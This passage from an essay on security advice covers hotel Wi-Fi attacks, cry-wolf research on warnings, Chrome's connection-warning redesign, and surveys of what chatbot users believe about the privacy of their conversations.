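*The Hacklore Letter and Privacy*, a post on the Low Entropy blog, agrees with the letter's signatories about Wi-Fi, USB ports, Bluetooth and passwords, and calls updates, multi-factor authentication and password managers the best security advice available. But it objects that the letter gives up on privacy. A QR code on a restaurant table usually exists in only one place, so scanning it reveals where the person is. Many restaurants use the same outside company for menus and payments, which can build a record of where someone eats, when, and how much they spend. The post stresses that this loss of privacy is a certainty and not a risk, because it happens on every visit.

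The blogger does not clear cookies either, because it's too inconvenient, and recommends opening QR codes in a private browsing window instead. So this is an argument for better privacy advice rather than for keeping the old rules. Lord has said that the campaign currently focuses on the security of accounts and devices, not on privacy.

The 2026 attacks on hotel Wi-Fi are a more serious problem for the letter. Since early May, attackers have taken over the equipment behind sign-in pages at hotels and conference centres around the world, according to iTnews' *Russia-linked "Midnight Blizzard" group hijacks hotel wi-fi with CaptiveCrunch*. Microsoft (2026), which attributes the campaign to part of a Russian state hacking group, found that the attackers sent guests to fake login pages and offered them malware disguised as browser or system updates. It also found similar equipment and management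 systems at many venues, which suggests the attackers may have got in through a shared supplier.

The security company ReliaQuest reported related attacks in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia. Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues explain in *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* that the attackers changed the hotel's equipment so that a laptop looking up a genuine Microsoft address received the attackers' address instead. In a few cases, the victim then saw a request to approve a login that the attackers had started. Approving it let the attackers into the account with the second login step already complete, so ordinary multi-factor authentication did not help.

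Travellers who used their phone's data connection would have escaped, and so would anyone who strictly followed the old rule. The signatories can answer that they excluded high-risk people, but a sales manager at a conference would have read the letter as applying to them. The laptops belonged to staff in finance, law, health care, energy and retail, and Capraro and colleagues think the attackers were targeting travelling employees wherever they connected. The attacks are evidence that some people facing a state-level attacker don't know it, contrary to what the blogger at Low Entropy says.

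The attacks don't justify a return to telling everyone to avoid public Wi-Fi. Capraro and colleagues give no number of stolen accounts, and their main remedy is for employers to set up a VPN that starts automatically and carries all of a work laptop's traffic, which an employer can do once for the whole company. On a personal device, the useful advice is about the sign-in page, where people should not enter the password to any other account, install anything or approve a login they didn't start.

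In the Consumer Reports article, another security professional, Davis, argues for keeping good habits even when an attack is extremely unlikely. The hotel attacks partly support him, because a risk that had nearly disappeared came back in a new form. But most people had learned to avoid banking in cafés, and these attackers wanted Microsoft work accounts. People who had learned why public Wi-Fi was dangerous, and then why it mostly stopped being so, would have been better able to notice a strange update on a hotel sign-in page.

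Researchers will keep finding weaknesses in Wi-Fi. SecurityWeek's *New ‘AirSnitch’ Attack Shows Wi-Fi Client Isolation Could Be a False Sense* reports that researchers could bypass client isolation, the feature that keeps devices on the same network apart, and that every router they tested was vulnerable to at least one attack. An attacker who bypasses client isolation still faces the encryption between the browser and the website.

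### Why chatbots are a different case

Someone who opens ChatGPT on a café's Wi-Fi is as safe from other people on the network as someone who opens their bank's website. HTTPS protects the message only on its way to OpenAI, because the company's computers have to read it to answer it. The FTC points out that scam websites can also encrypt a visitor's data in transit and still steal it on arrival. OpenAI isn't running a scam, but it does receive the readable message, and by default it keeps it until the user deletes the chat.

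Encryption therefore removed most of the reason to avoid public Wi-Fi, but not the reason to be careful with chatbots. The closest equivalent for chatbots would be a zero data retention agreement, and the thefts that Dragos uncovered showed that even this protection is incomplete.

Outsiders can also check encryption more easily than they can check how a company handles chats. A browser shows whether a connection uses HTTPS, and Google can count how many do, but nobody outside OpenAI can see whether it erased a particular chat within 30 days. The FTC could tell the public that Wi-Fi is usually safe because many people had measured the use of encryption, whereas a similar statement about a chatbot would depend largely on what the provider says.

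"Treat it as public" also has more evidence behind it than the USB rule. Nobody has verified a case of an ordinary traveller being hacked through a public charger, whereas search engines indexed hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. Lisa Plaggemier, who runs the National Cybersecurity Alliance, signed the open letter even though the Alliance tells people not to enter anything into AI that they wouldn't post. The two positions are consistent because the campaign doesn't cover privacy. But the signatories want guidance to be "accurate, proportional, and actionable", and the Alliance's rule, though always actionable, is disproportionate for a question about a lease and inaccurate if people take it as a description of what happens to their chats.

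The compliance budget applies to advice about chatbots too. On the invented figures for the blood test, an adviser who can give only one tip about ChatGPT should tell people to lock their phones rather than opt out of training. A long page that gives both tips equal weight makes people more likely to follow neither, or to follow only the less useful one.

Advisers could make chatbot rules easier to retire by giving the reason for each one. A person who had read "avoid public Wi-Fi, because most websites don't encrypt your traffic" could have seen by 2020 that the reason no longer held. Likewise, someone who reads "take your name off the test result, because the provider keeps the file until you delete it" knows to check whether the provider still keeps files that long.

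## Ice warnings and a betting game: instructions against probabilities

The old advice on Wi-Fi and USB ports gave instructions without the probability of harm. Weather forecasters can tell a town to evacuate, tell it that the chance of flooding is 30%, or do both. Researchers have compared these two kinds of warning in experiments where each person makes the same kind of choice dozens of times. Chatbot users face a similar choice with each message, since they can risk a loss or accept the drawbacks of withholding something as a precaution.

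A false alarm is a warning of harm that doesn't happen. After several false alarms, people may trust the next warning less and ignore it. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after the shepherd boy in Aesop's fable. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz brought the idea into research in a 1984 book. According to the science magazine Nautilus, he threatened people with painful electric shocks, then cancelled them, and found that each cancelled threat made his warnings less credible. A worst-case rule warns about every message, so it seems especially prone to this effect.

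### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked psychology students to play the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, the students saw a forecast of the low temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. Under the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was 20% or more. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), reports the experiment in more detail.

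Eight groups also got advice from a computer program, which recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached a set threshold. LeClerc varied the threshold from 10% to 40%, because a lower threshold means more recommendations to salt and more false alarms. For each threshold, one group saw only the forecast and the advice, and another also saw the chance of freezing. A ninth group got the temperature forecast with no advice.

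The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. The last two columns give the average expected cost of the students' choices, counting $1,000 for a salted night and $5,000 times the chance of freezing for an unsalted one.

| Program recommends salt at | Nights it did so | False alarms | Freezes missed | Cost per night, advice alone | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
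| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

With the threshold at 20%, the correct level, showing students the probability along with the advice saved $59 a night. Compared with students who had no advice, those who saw only the advice made the recommended choice about 11% more often, and those who also saw the probability did so about 20% more often. Raising the threshold to 30% removed 11 false alarms but saved only $16 a night and did not improve adherence. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance.

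This was a weak test of cutting false alarms, since the higher threshold lowered the false alarm rate only from 64% to 60%. Halving the rate might do much more good, but moving a threshold can't achieve that. Even at a 40% threshold, more than half of the recommendations were false alarms, and the program missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

The cry-wolf effect is clearest between the 10% and 20% thresholds. Students given the 10% advice saw nine more false alarms, and their trust in the forecasts was 2.33 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.63 for the 20% group. They followed the advice only 5% more often than students without any, while the 20% group followed it 16% more often, and their choices cost $37 more a night than the 20% group's. In the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn call false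 alarms "a subtle contributing factor" to people ignoring warnings. The figures for adherence and cost may overstate the effect, because the 10% program recommended salt on 11 nights when the chance of freezing was below 20%. Students who ignored it on those nights were right, and students who obeyed it paid more because the advice was worse.

Salting every night would be the worst-case rule applied to roads, and it would have cost $1,000 a night. The average cost was higher than that in all four groups that got advice alone, and only slightly lower in three of the four groups that also saw the probability. LeClerc excluded students who salted every night from the analysis, assuming they wanted to guarantee themselves a small cash prize. The rule did well because the average chance of freezing was 29%, above the 20% at which salting pays. The best possible choices would have cost $920 a night,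 so a student who salted every night without looking at a forecast would have paid only $80 a night more. The blood test is the opposite case, because its invented chance of exposure was far below the break-even point.

In an earlier version of the task, advice alone made no meaningful difference. Students followed it for an average of three nights before giving up. LeClerc also told students how the program worked out its advice and that following it would leave them better off in the long run, but this didn't help.

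Showing students probabilities also had a drawback in that earlier version. The penalty was $6,000, so salting paid off once the chance of freezing reached 17%. But when the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only the temperature. They probably felt that a one-in-five chance was too low to spend money on.

### A hundred rounds of paying or risking

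Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, studied the same kind of choice without the weather. Their 240 players, students at an American university, each played 100 rounds on a computer. In each round, a player could risk losing 100 tokens or pay a fixed cost to avoid the risk. The cost was 25 tokens for half of the players and 75 for the other half. The chance of the loss varied by round, and everyone knew that it would average 50%.

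Bolton and Katok divided the players at each cost into four groups of 30. The first group was told only the average, the second also saw the exact probability for each round, the third instead saw a recommendation to take the risk or to pay, and the fourth saw both. The recommendation was always the choice with the lower expected loss, and the instructions told players that following it would earn them the most on average.

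A player who knows only the average should pay when paying costs 25 and take the risk when paying costs 75. Bolton and Katok call this the status quo action, and most players without a forecast took it. In some rounds the probability is low or high enough that the player should do the opposite. The table shows how often players made the best choice, separating rounds where that was the status quo action from rounds where it was the opposite.

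| Information each round | Cost 25: paying is best (usual) | Cost 25: risking is best (exception) | Cost 75: risking is best (usual) | Cost 75: paying is best (exception) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 28% | 77% | 22% |
| Probability | 78% | 94% | 81% | 88% |
| Recommendation | 87% | 68% | 86% | 62% |
| Both | 83% | 91% | 83% | 82% |

Recommendations were better at keeping players to their usual action, and probabilities were much better at getting them to depart from it. In every column, players who saw both came within seven percentage points of those who saw only the better format. It made little difference whether the usual action was to pay or to take the risk.

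The two formats perform about equally well overall. If the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the usual action was the best one in about three-quarters of rounds. With the columns weighted that way, all six groups with a forecast score between 80% and 85%, and the two groups without one score about 60%. An adviser choosing between a recommendation and a probability therefore has to know which mistake matters more.

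Bolton and Katok think that recommendations did badly on the exceptions because of the cry-wolf effect. They related the number of wrong forecasts each player had already seen to that player's next choice, over 18,000 choices in all. Each wrong forecast lowered the odds that a player would make an exception when they should, by about 7% for players who saw probabilities and about 10% for players who saw only recommendations. Wrong forecasts did not make players abandon the usual action, because a player who stops trusting a forecast does what they would have done without it, which is the usual action.

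Their count of false alarms is broader than the usual meaning. It also includes rounds in which the forecast favoured taking the risk and the loss then happened, which a meteorologist would call a miss. The result is therefore about forecasts that look wrong afterwards, in either direction.

A recommendation of "pay" followed by no loss looks like a mistake. An 80% chance of loss should be followed by no loss one time in five, so the player has less reason to blame the forecaster. Bolton and Katok tested whether explaining the advice would work as well as giving the probability. In a second experiment, with 118 students at another university, they told some players that the advice came from comparing the cost with the average loss. The explanation weakened the cry-wolf effect slightly but did not clearly improve choices. Showing the probability raised the share of players who paid when they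 should, as before, but this time it also clearly reduced the share who took the risk when they should.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and people who ignore a correct one can die. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that the same kind of tornado would cause 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They also found that the harm from extra false alarms roughly equaled the benefit of earlier warning, so the weather service couldn't save lives just by warning more readily. But they counted casualties and couldn't tell whether the victims had ignored a warning.

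Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 weather events and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have done anything, and in particular to have taken shelter. According to their model, a false-alarm ratio ten points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting. Yet people didn't know their county's ratio. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the ratio in most of these areas was above 50%.

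*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states and found no cry-wolf effect on behaviour. Respondents also underestimated how many tornado warnings were false, guessing 39% on average when the ratio in their counties averaged about 87%. The county's ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a past warning. Asked how they would respond to a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions. Many reported relief and gratitude when a tornado failed to appear.

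Neither survey is conclusive. Only 11% of the numbers Trainor's team called led to an interview. False-alarm rates varied little in Lim and colleagues' sample because about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. Lim and colleagues also asked people what they would do next time, which is weak evidence of behaviour. Trainor's team asked about one recent event, which is somewhat better evidence. Together with the casualty figures, their survey suggests a real but modest cry-wolf effect, as in the road-salting experiment.

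The town of Carnation, in Washington State, shows a much larger one. It lies below a dam, and in July 2020 a siren and a recorded voice told residents that the dam had failed. They fled and were stuck in traffic until a sheriff confirmed that a work crew had set off the alarm by accident. Nautilus reports seven more false alarms by the spring of 2024. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. Residents learned for certain, within the hour, that the first warning had been false, but Trainor and colleagues point out that no official tells the public when a tornado warning turns out to be false.

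Outside the laboratory, Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, asked American households how they would respond to tornado warnings that gave a percentage. About 95% answered consistently, saying they would act at a certain level of risk and at every level above it. Ugarov estimated that such warnings would be worth $76 million to $139 million a year more than current yes-or-no warnings, partly because people for whom sheltering is costly could wait for a higher chance. These are stated intentions about an imagined evening at home, so the real gain could be smaller.

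### What carries over to chatbots

Most people who use a chatbot type their message and only occasionally hold something back. The closest match in Bolton and Katok's game is the version with a cost of 75, where players normally took the risk. When paying was the better choice, 88% of those who saw the probability paid, against 62% of those who saw a recommendation. This suggests that a person about to upload a blood test with their name on it to an unfamiliar app is more likely to stop if the adviser says how likely exposure is than if the adviser only says "don't".

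The players' recommendations were better than the advice most chatbot users get. They changed from round to round, and each was the better choice on average. A worst-case rule would have told players to pay in all 100 rounds. At a cost of 25 tokens a round, that would have been fairly good advice, since always taking the risk would have lost them 50 tokens a round on average. At a cost of 75, always paying would have cost 50% more than always taking the risk, so players would have been right to ignore the rule. Nobody has tested how long they would follow it.

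Every player also had the same cost and the same possible loss. Bolton and Katok acknowledge that a recommendation that suits one person may be wrong for another, but they leave the problem aside. The problem is large for chatbot advice, because a nurse and a journalist can type the same sentence and have very different things to lose. If they are given a probability, each can weigh the risk against the loss they know they would face.

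But the players saw an exact percentage, which nobody can give a chatbot user. Advisers usually rely on words such as "rare" or "unlikely", which people interpret very differently. Bolton and Katok cite research by Budescu and colleagues (2012) in which readers interpreted such words more consistently when a range of numbers appeared beside them. A chatbot adviser could add ranges for a few routes. For example, government requests for chats affect so few ChatGPT accounts that "very rare, fewer than one account in a million" would be a fair description for most people.

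People can treat small probabilities as zero, as the road-salting students showed. Someone who reads that the chance of exposure is 1 in 10,000 may take it as permission to include a password, so a plain "never paste a password" is safer. Most people probably keep passwords out of chats already, and in the betting game, recommendations worked better than probabilities at keeping players to what they usually did.

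LeClerc also suggests conveying a small risk by comparing it with a smaller one. By one estimate, a smoker's chance of lung cancer is about 1.25%, which sounds low but is almost six times a non-smoker's. This method can make people too cautious, but an adviser could still use it to compare services, such as a small app built on someone else's model and the model maker's own app.

Advisers can give a recommendation and a probability together. The players who saw both did nearly as well as the better group in every case, and the road-salting students did best with both. For the blood test, that would mean telling the person to delete the name and saying roughly how likely exposure is.

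### When nobody learns the outcome

In both experiments, people saw what happened after every choice. Bolton and Katok's players also saw whether the loss would have happened in rounds when they had paid to avoid it. A chatbot user almost never finds out whether anyone read a diagnosis they included, and never finds out whether anyone would have read one they left out.

With complete feedback, people would soon stop trusting the worst-case rule. If the chance of exposure is 1 in 10,000, then 9,999 of every 10,000 warnings are false alarms, a far worse record than that of tornado warnings. Without feedback, people don't see that these warnings were false alarms. Even the people in the tornado surveys, who could see the weather for themselves, believed that warnings were much more accurate than they were. People who are told to treat every chat as public may go on believing the adviser for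 years.

They may not keep obeying, though. LeClerc cites research showing that people who learn about a rare event from experience judge it less likely than people who read a description of it. Hundreds of chats with no visible consequence give users that kind of experience, and they may take the silence as evidence that nothing happened. The survey by Trainor and colleagues offers similar evidence, because people in counties with many false alarms acted less on warnings while still thinking false alarms were uncommon. So people may follow a worst-case rule about chatbots less over time, even if their beliefs stay much the same. This is a guess based on tornado research, since no experiment has tested the same advice with and without feedback.

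The little feedback that chatbot users get is one-sided. The news reports that search engines have indexed Grok conversations, but not that other chats stayed private. Such incidents make reassuring advice look wrong and the worst-case rule look right. Nautilus describes an experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues in which people spent points on protection against extreme seasons. Forecasts with many false alarms made them spend less. Forecasts that often missed an extreme season made them spend more, whatever the forecast was, because they stopped believing predictions of a normal season.

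Calibrated guidance is therefore more exposed to misses than to false alarms. A reader who was told "your chats are safe" will stop trusting the adviser after the first leak, but an estimate of "about 1 in 10,000" already allows for one. This is consistent with the smaller loss of trust among players who saw probabilities. However, a reader can't check the estimate. Someone who sends five messages a day would meet a 1 in 10,000 event about once in five and a half years, so even a user who heard about every exposure could not tell that figure from one ten times lower.

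Advisers can get feedback more easily than users because they can test many messages at once, as the security company Dragos did with its planted keys. Repeating such tests on commonly used services would give advisers a record to check their figures against and give readers a reason to believe those figures.

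## Chrome's connection warning: safer behaviour without understanding

Unlike a forecaster, a web browser can briefly stop people as well as advise them, because it loads the pages they ask for. Google redesigned a warning that does this in its browser, Chrome, and measured both what people understood and what they did.

### What the warning is for

HTTPS encrypts traffic and checks that the server belongs to the website the user asked for. The website proves this with a certificate, a digital document issued by an organisation that vouches for websites' identities. If the check fails, someone on the network may be posing as the website, so the browser halts the connection and shows a full-page warning. The user can then go back or carry on.

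Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), named three things that a person should understand at that point. (SSL is an older name for the encryption behind HTTPS.)

- **The source of the threat.** The attacker is somewhere between the user's computer and the website, for example on an airport's Wi-Fi. The website itself is not the danger, so trusting the website is no reason to carry on.
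- **The data at risk.** An attacker could get at everything the user has on that one website, including old bank statements, but nothing on other websites or on the user's computer.
- **The chance of a false alarm.** A badly configured website or a Wi-Fi sign-in page can trigger the warning when nobody is attacking. Banks rarely make such mistakes, so a warning on a bank's website is more likely to be real.

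Some warnings do signal attacks, such as those Syrians saw when their telecoms ministry allegedly attacked connections to Facebook. But Acer, Stark and colleagues, in *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (2017), found that other causes trigger hundreds of millions of spurious warnings a month. People can also get the reasoning about false alarms backwards. In an earlier study, six non-expert interviewees thought they could ignore warnings on bank websites because banks have good security.

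Felt and colleagues wrote that "comprehension is our preferred goal, but adherence is an alternative" when they could not achieve comprehension.

### What people understood

Chrome's old warning told users that the server had presented a certificate from "an entity that is not trusted by your computer's operating system". The team replaced this with the headline "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit cards. The text's reading level fell from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade on a standard readability formula.

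To test it, the team collected 7,537 answers from American internet users, who each answered a question to get past a website's paywall. Each question came with a picture of a warning in a neutral layout, with either the new text or the text from one of four existing browsers. About 300 people answered each question for each text.

To test whether people understood the source of the threat, the researchers asked what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email. The correct answer was that a hacker might read their email, and the other choice was that their computer might get malware. To test whether people understood which data was at risk, the researchers had them choose from five answers about what a hacker might see on Facebook (correct answer: photos) or on Bank of America's website (correct answer: bank statements).

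| Warning text | Source of the threat, correct | Data at risk on Facebook, correct | Data at risk at the bank, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Chrome text | 49.2% | 12% | 18% |
| Old Chrome text | 37.7% | 14% | 18% |
| Internet Explorer | 39.3% | 10% | 19% |
| Firefox | 39.3% | 11% | 20% |
| Safari | 35.9% | 13% | 14% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 20% | 20% |

People who saw the new text did only as well as a coin toss when asked about the source of the threat. People who saw the older texts did worse, so those texts seem to have pushed them towards the wrong answer.

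When asked which data was at risk, most people chose "All of the above". With the new text, 75% did so for Facebook and 65% for the bank. That answer is wrong for the bank, because a hacker watching the connection can't see the documents on someone's computer. It is more defensible for Facebook, where users can post films as well as photos. Most people believed something close to the worst case, and naming specific kinds of data did not correct them.

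The third question asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely a hacker was to see their bank balance or the films they had watched, so it has no percentage of correct answers. They rated the bank as riskier under all five texts, and Felt and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign that people can judge false alarms. But a person could give the same ratings just because hackers want bank details more than film titles, without knowing anything about badly configured websites.

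The respondents faced no real danger and wanted to get to an article, so they may have read carelessly. Real users don't read much either. They decide on half of Chrome's warnings within 2.1 seconds.

### What people did

The team then tested the warnings on users of pre-release versions of Chrome, who saw them during ordinary browsing between 24 June and 24 July 2014. Chrome randomly assigned each user to one of four versions of the warning, and each version produced more than 4,000 results.

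| Version | Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | Old | 30.9% |
| B | New | Old | 32.1% |
| C | New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| D | New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Changing the text (A to B) raised adherence by 1.2 percentage points, and changing the design (B to C) raised it by another 26.2. Google released version C to all Chrome users in August 2014. Among users who share statistics with Google, adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62% after the release. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty doesn't explain the gain. Chrome counted 20 million warnings in the first few weeks, so a 25-point rise means that people obeyed about five million more of them.

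Nobody knows how many of those five million involved an attacker. Chrome's statistics did not distinguish attacks from false alarms, so the team could not tell whether people were more or less careful when the danger was real. Under the cost-loss rule, obeying a warning is worthwhile only if enough warnings are real. Suppose giving up on a page is 50 cents' worth of trouble and an interception would cost $500. Going back is then better if more than 1 in 1,000 such warnings is real. Warnings for a bank's website may well meet that threshold, but those for a small club's website with a lapsed certificate may not.

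### Why design worked when text did not

Felt and colleagues call their approach opinionated design, meaning visual cues that promote a recommended choice. The old warning made the two choices look equally important. The new one shows the safe choice as a bright blue button and hides the link for carrying on until the user clicks "Advanced". These cues can guide even people who don't read the warning, which better text can't do.

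Earlier experiments had ruled out some simpler explanations. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that people dismissed about 70% of Chrome's connection warnings and only a third of Firefox's. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues then showed Chrome users several variants, including a close copy of Firefox's warning, and recorded 130,754 results. The copy lowered the share of warnings dismissed from 67.9% to 56.1%. Adding a drawing of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light to Chrome's own warning changed the share by less than two percentage points. The extra click in the Firefox copy did little, because 98% of people who took the first step past the warning also took the second.

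The hidden link in the 2015 design probably does more than add a click. Felt and colleagues suggest that people assume the browser doesn't recommend a hidden choice, and that looking for it gives them a little longer to think. They also worried that some people never find it. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings*, which describes Firefox's later redesign, reports that half of the eight people in a usability test did not notice the "Advanced" button or feel any need to click it. Some of the extra adherence in Chrome may therefore come from people who didn't know they had a choice. Google monitored its help pages and saw no complaints from people who couldn't get through, but someone who thinks a website is unavailable has little reason to complain.

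In a slide deck also called *Improving SSL warnings*, Felt gave the old and new warnings letter grades. The new text got an A for plain language and brevity, but the grade for giving enough information fell from an A to a D, which illustrates the difficulty of explaining a risk in one sentence. The grade for making the safe choice attractive rose from an F to an A. Adherence nearly doubled even though the grade for giving a clear instruction fell from a B to a C.

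### Whether people understand better now

Later work has found improved behaviour more often than improved understanding. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports a survey of more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment they met real warnings. They gave many reasons for obeying or ignoring a warning, and these varied with the situation. The survey found no single failure that a better design could fix, and the study concludes that further progress means clearing up many smaller misunderstandings.

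The word "connection" in Chrome's headline may mislead people. Mozilla found that it made people think their internet service was faulty, and removed it from Firefox's headline. In a paid survey, the share of people who said they would try to ignore the warning was 22% to 50% lower with the new Firefox pages. Mozilla also says the redesign met its comprehension goal, but the survey results it published are about what people intended to do, which is weaker evidence than Chrome's counts of real clicks.

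*Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) reviewed the research and concluded that adherence to warnings had risen in the major browsers while comprehension remained low. People most often ignored a warning because they knew and trusted the website. That is sensible when they are visiting their own site or their employer's internal one, where a faulty certificate is a likely cause of the warning, but it is a mistake on a bank's site, because an attacker on the network can intercept the connection however trustworthy the bank is.

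Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *I'm trying not to get hacked*, a study of only seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities. When Chrome's warning appeared, five chose "Back to safety", some without reading the text, and nobody continued to the website. The participants knew the study was about security, which may have made them more careful than they would be at home.

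Google has extended the method. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in October, in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026), that Chrome now asks all users for permission by default before it opens an unencrypted website. To limit false alarms, Chrome doesn't keep repeating the warning for sites a user visits regularly. In a trial described by Thompson and colleagues, the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week.

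### The argument for steering people

Defenders of worst-case rules can find a good deal of support in this result. A Google team followed the published advice on clear writing and tested its warning on thousands of people, but could not teach them one fact about one risk. Advice on chatbots has to explain several routes of exposure, each with a different probability. Defenders can argue that if people won't understand these, it is better to steer them towards caution, and that the new Chrome warning shows steering works.

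But in Chrome, a button changed people's behaviour, while changing the warning's text had almost no effect. About 70% of people proceeded past the old warning, even though it included the words "You should not proceed". "Treat it as public" is also text. Recommendations did change choices in the betting game, but players there had little to do except choose, whereas people open a chatbot, like a web page, to get something else done.

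Chrome's steering also depends on calibration that users don't see. The browser interrupts people only when a connection fails a check, and the team reserved red backgrounds for malware and phishing warnings, which it considered riskier and which were less often false alarms. The strength of the warning matches the evidence, and users benefit without having to understand it. A worst-case rule lacks this calibration because it gives the same instruction about a password and a recipe.

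Even for browsers, experts disagree about how strongly to steer users away from unencrypted websites. In *HTTPS-Only Modes* (2025), Davitt and Murdoch surveyed members of the Tor community. Tor is a browser that hides its users' location by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers. Of the 28 people who gave usable answers, 23 said that the risk of an unencrypted website depends on what the visitor does there. Sixteen thought users needed to understand what encryption protects, and eight thought they didn't. Davitt and Murdoch criticise designers for judging connection warnings only by how many people turn back. Felt and colleagues did measure comprehension in 2015, but Google released the new warning even though it had failed on that measure.

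Measuring a warning's success only by how many people turn back can count good judgement as failure. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* summarises a 2008 survey of 400 browser users. Those who understood the warnings were more likely to obey them when a certificate belonged to a different website, but considered an expired certificate a low risk. Understanding seems to have made them more selective. Felt and colleagues left open whether better understanding would make people obey warnings more or less often overall.

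Davitt and Murdoch point out that the case for always turning people away gets stronger as encryption spreads, because the warning then blocks fewer legitimate websites. Turning back can also help other people. Felt's 2014 team hoped that website owners who lost visitors would fix their certificates. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) sets a deadline of 15 March 2027 for websites to replace certificates that depend on an older type of key, after which Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. Chatbots lack both advantages, because most questions that people might withhold are harmless and a provider can't tell what someone decided not to type.

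Design can also steer people away from safer behaviour. Johnson and colleagues note that websites often use misleading wording and visual cues to get people to accept tracking, and three of their seven participants mistook a cookie banner for a step in logging in. The company that designs the screen chooses which button to highlight. Google loses little when a Chrome user turns back from a faulty website, but a chatbot company that trains on users' chats has a reason to want more of them.

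Nothing checks a chatbot user's message before they send it unless they have installed a tool to do so. A browser can offer everyone the same safe choice, which is to leave, but in a chatbot the safe choice depends on the message. Users should leave out a password, but if they have a question about a blood test, they should delete their name and then ask. Someone with chest pain should call an ambulance, and a warning that only made them close the chat could do harm if they had not yet realised they needed one.

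## What chatbot users believe and do

Evidence about chatbot users comes mostly from surveys and interviews, with a few short experiments, so it shows what people believe better than what they type. Nobody can count the messages that people decide not to send to a chatbot, although Chrome can count how many people turn back at a warning.

### Concern and disclosure

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and the group as a whole considered these conversations more sensitive than emails. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances, 27% their mental health and 13% legal matters. These figures imply that at least 29% of the sample both rated chats as sensitive and had discussed health or wellness in them.

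Researchers call this gap between worry and behaviour the privacy paradox. The cost-loss rule helps explain it, because a person can consider a chat sensitive and still ask a question if the answer is useful and exposure is unlikely. The "health or wellness" category also includes minor questions, such as one about a sore knee. On a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, respondents gave an average of 40 to the statement that their chats would stay private. That average indicates mild doubt rather than a belief that every chat is public, though individual answers varied widely.

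Raising people's concern may not make them disclose less. Masur and Ranzini repeated three well-known studies of social networks. Earlier work had found that people with more privacy concerns shared less, but in the new data they shared more. Perhaps those who had shared more had more to worry about.

Tran's team also gave each respondent 30 invented cases in which someone received ChatGPT conversations. Respondents judged the sharing more favorably when the user had agreed to it and when somebody had removed names and other identifying details. Whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurance company or a big technology company made no detectable difference. People following calibrated guidance would weigh a reviewer at OpenAI differently from an employer, but these answers suggest that few people make such distinctions unprompted. The team did not ask about recipients whom respondents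 knew personally, and people may distinguish those more easily.

There is less evidence on what people type. Nezhad and colleagues watched ten people use a chatbot for tasks whose materials contained sensitive details. Without a privacy prompt, eight showed no sign of trying to protect the details and gave the chatbot most of them. One sometimes left out the "from" and "to" lines of emails, and one hardly used the chatbot. The details were not the participants' own, so the participants may have been less careful than they would be with their own blood test.

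### How people rate privacy settings

The most detailed study of users' views on privacy settings is *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, from Duke University (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined 87 chatbot apps and found nine kinds of privacy or security control. They then recruited 354 American adults who used a chatbot for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each person imagined talking to a new chatbot about anxiety, low mood or a difficult relationship, and rated four of the nine controls.

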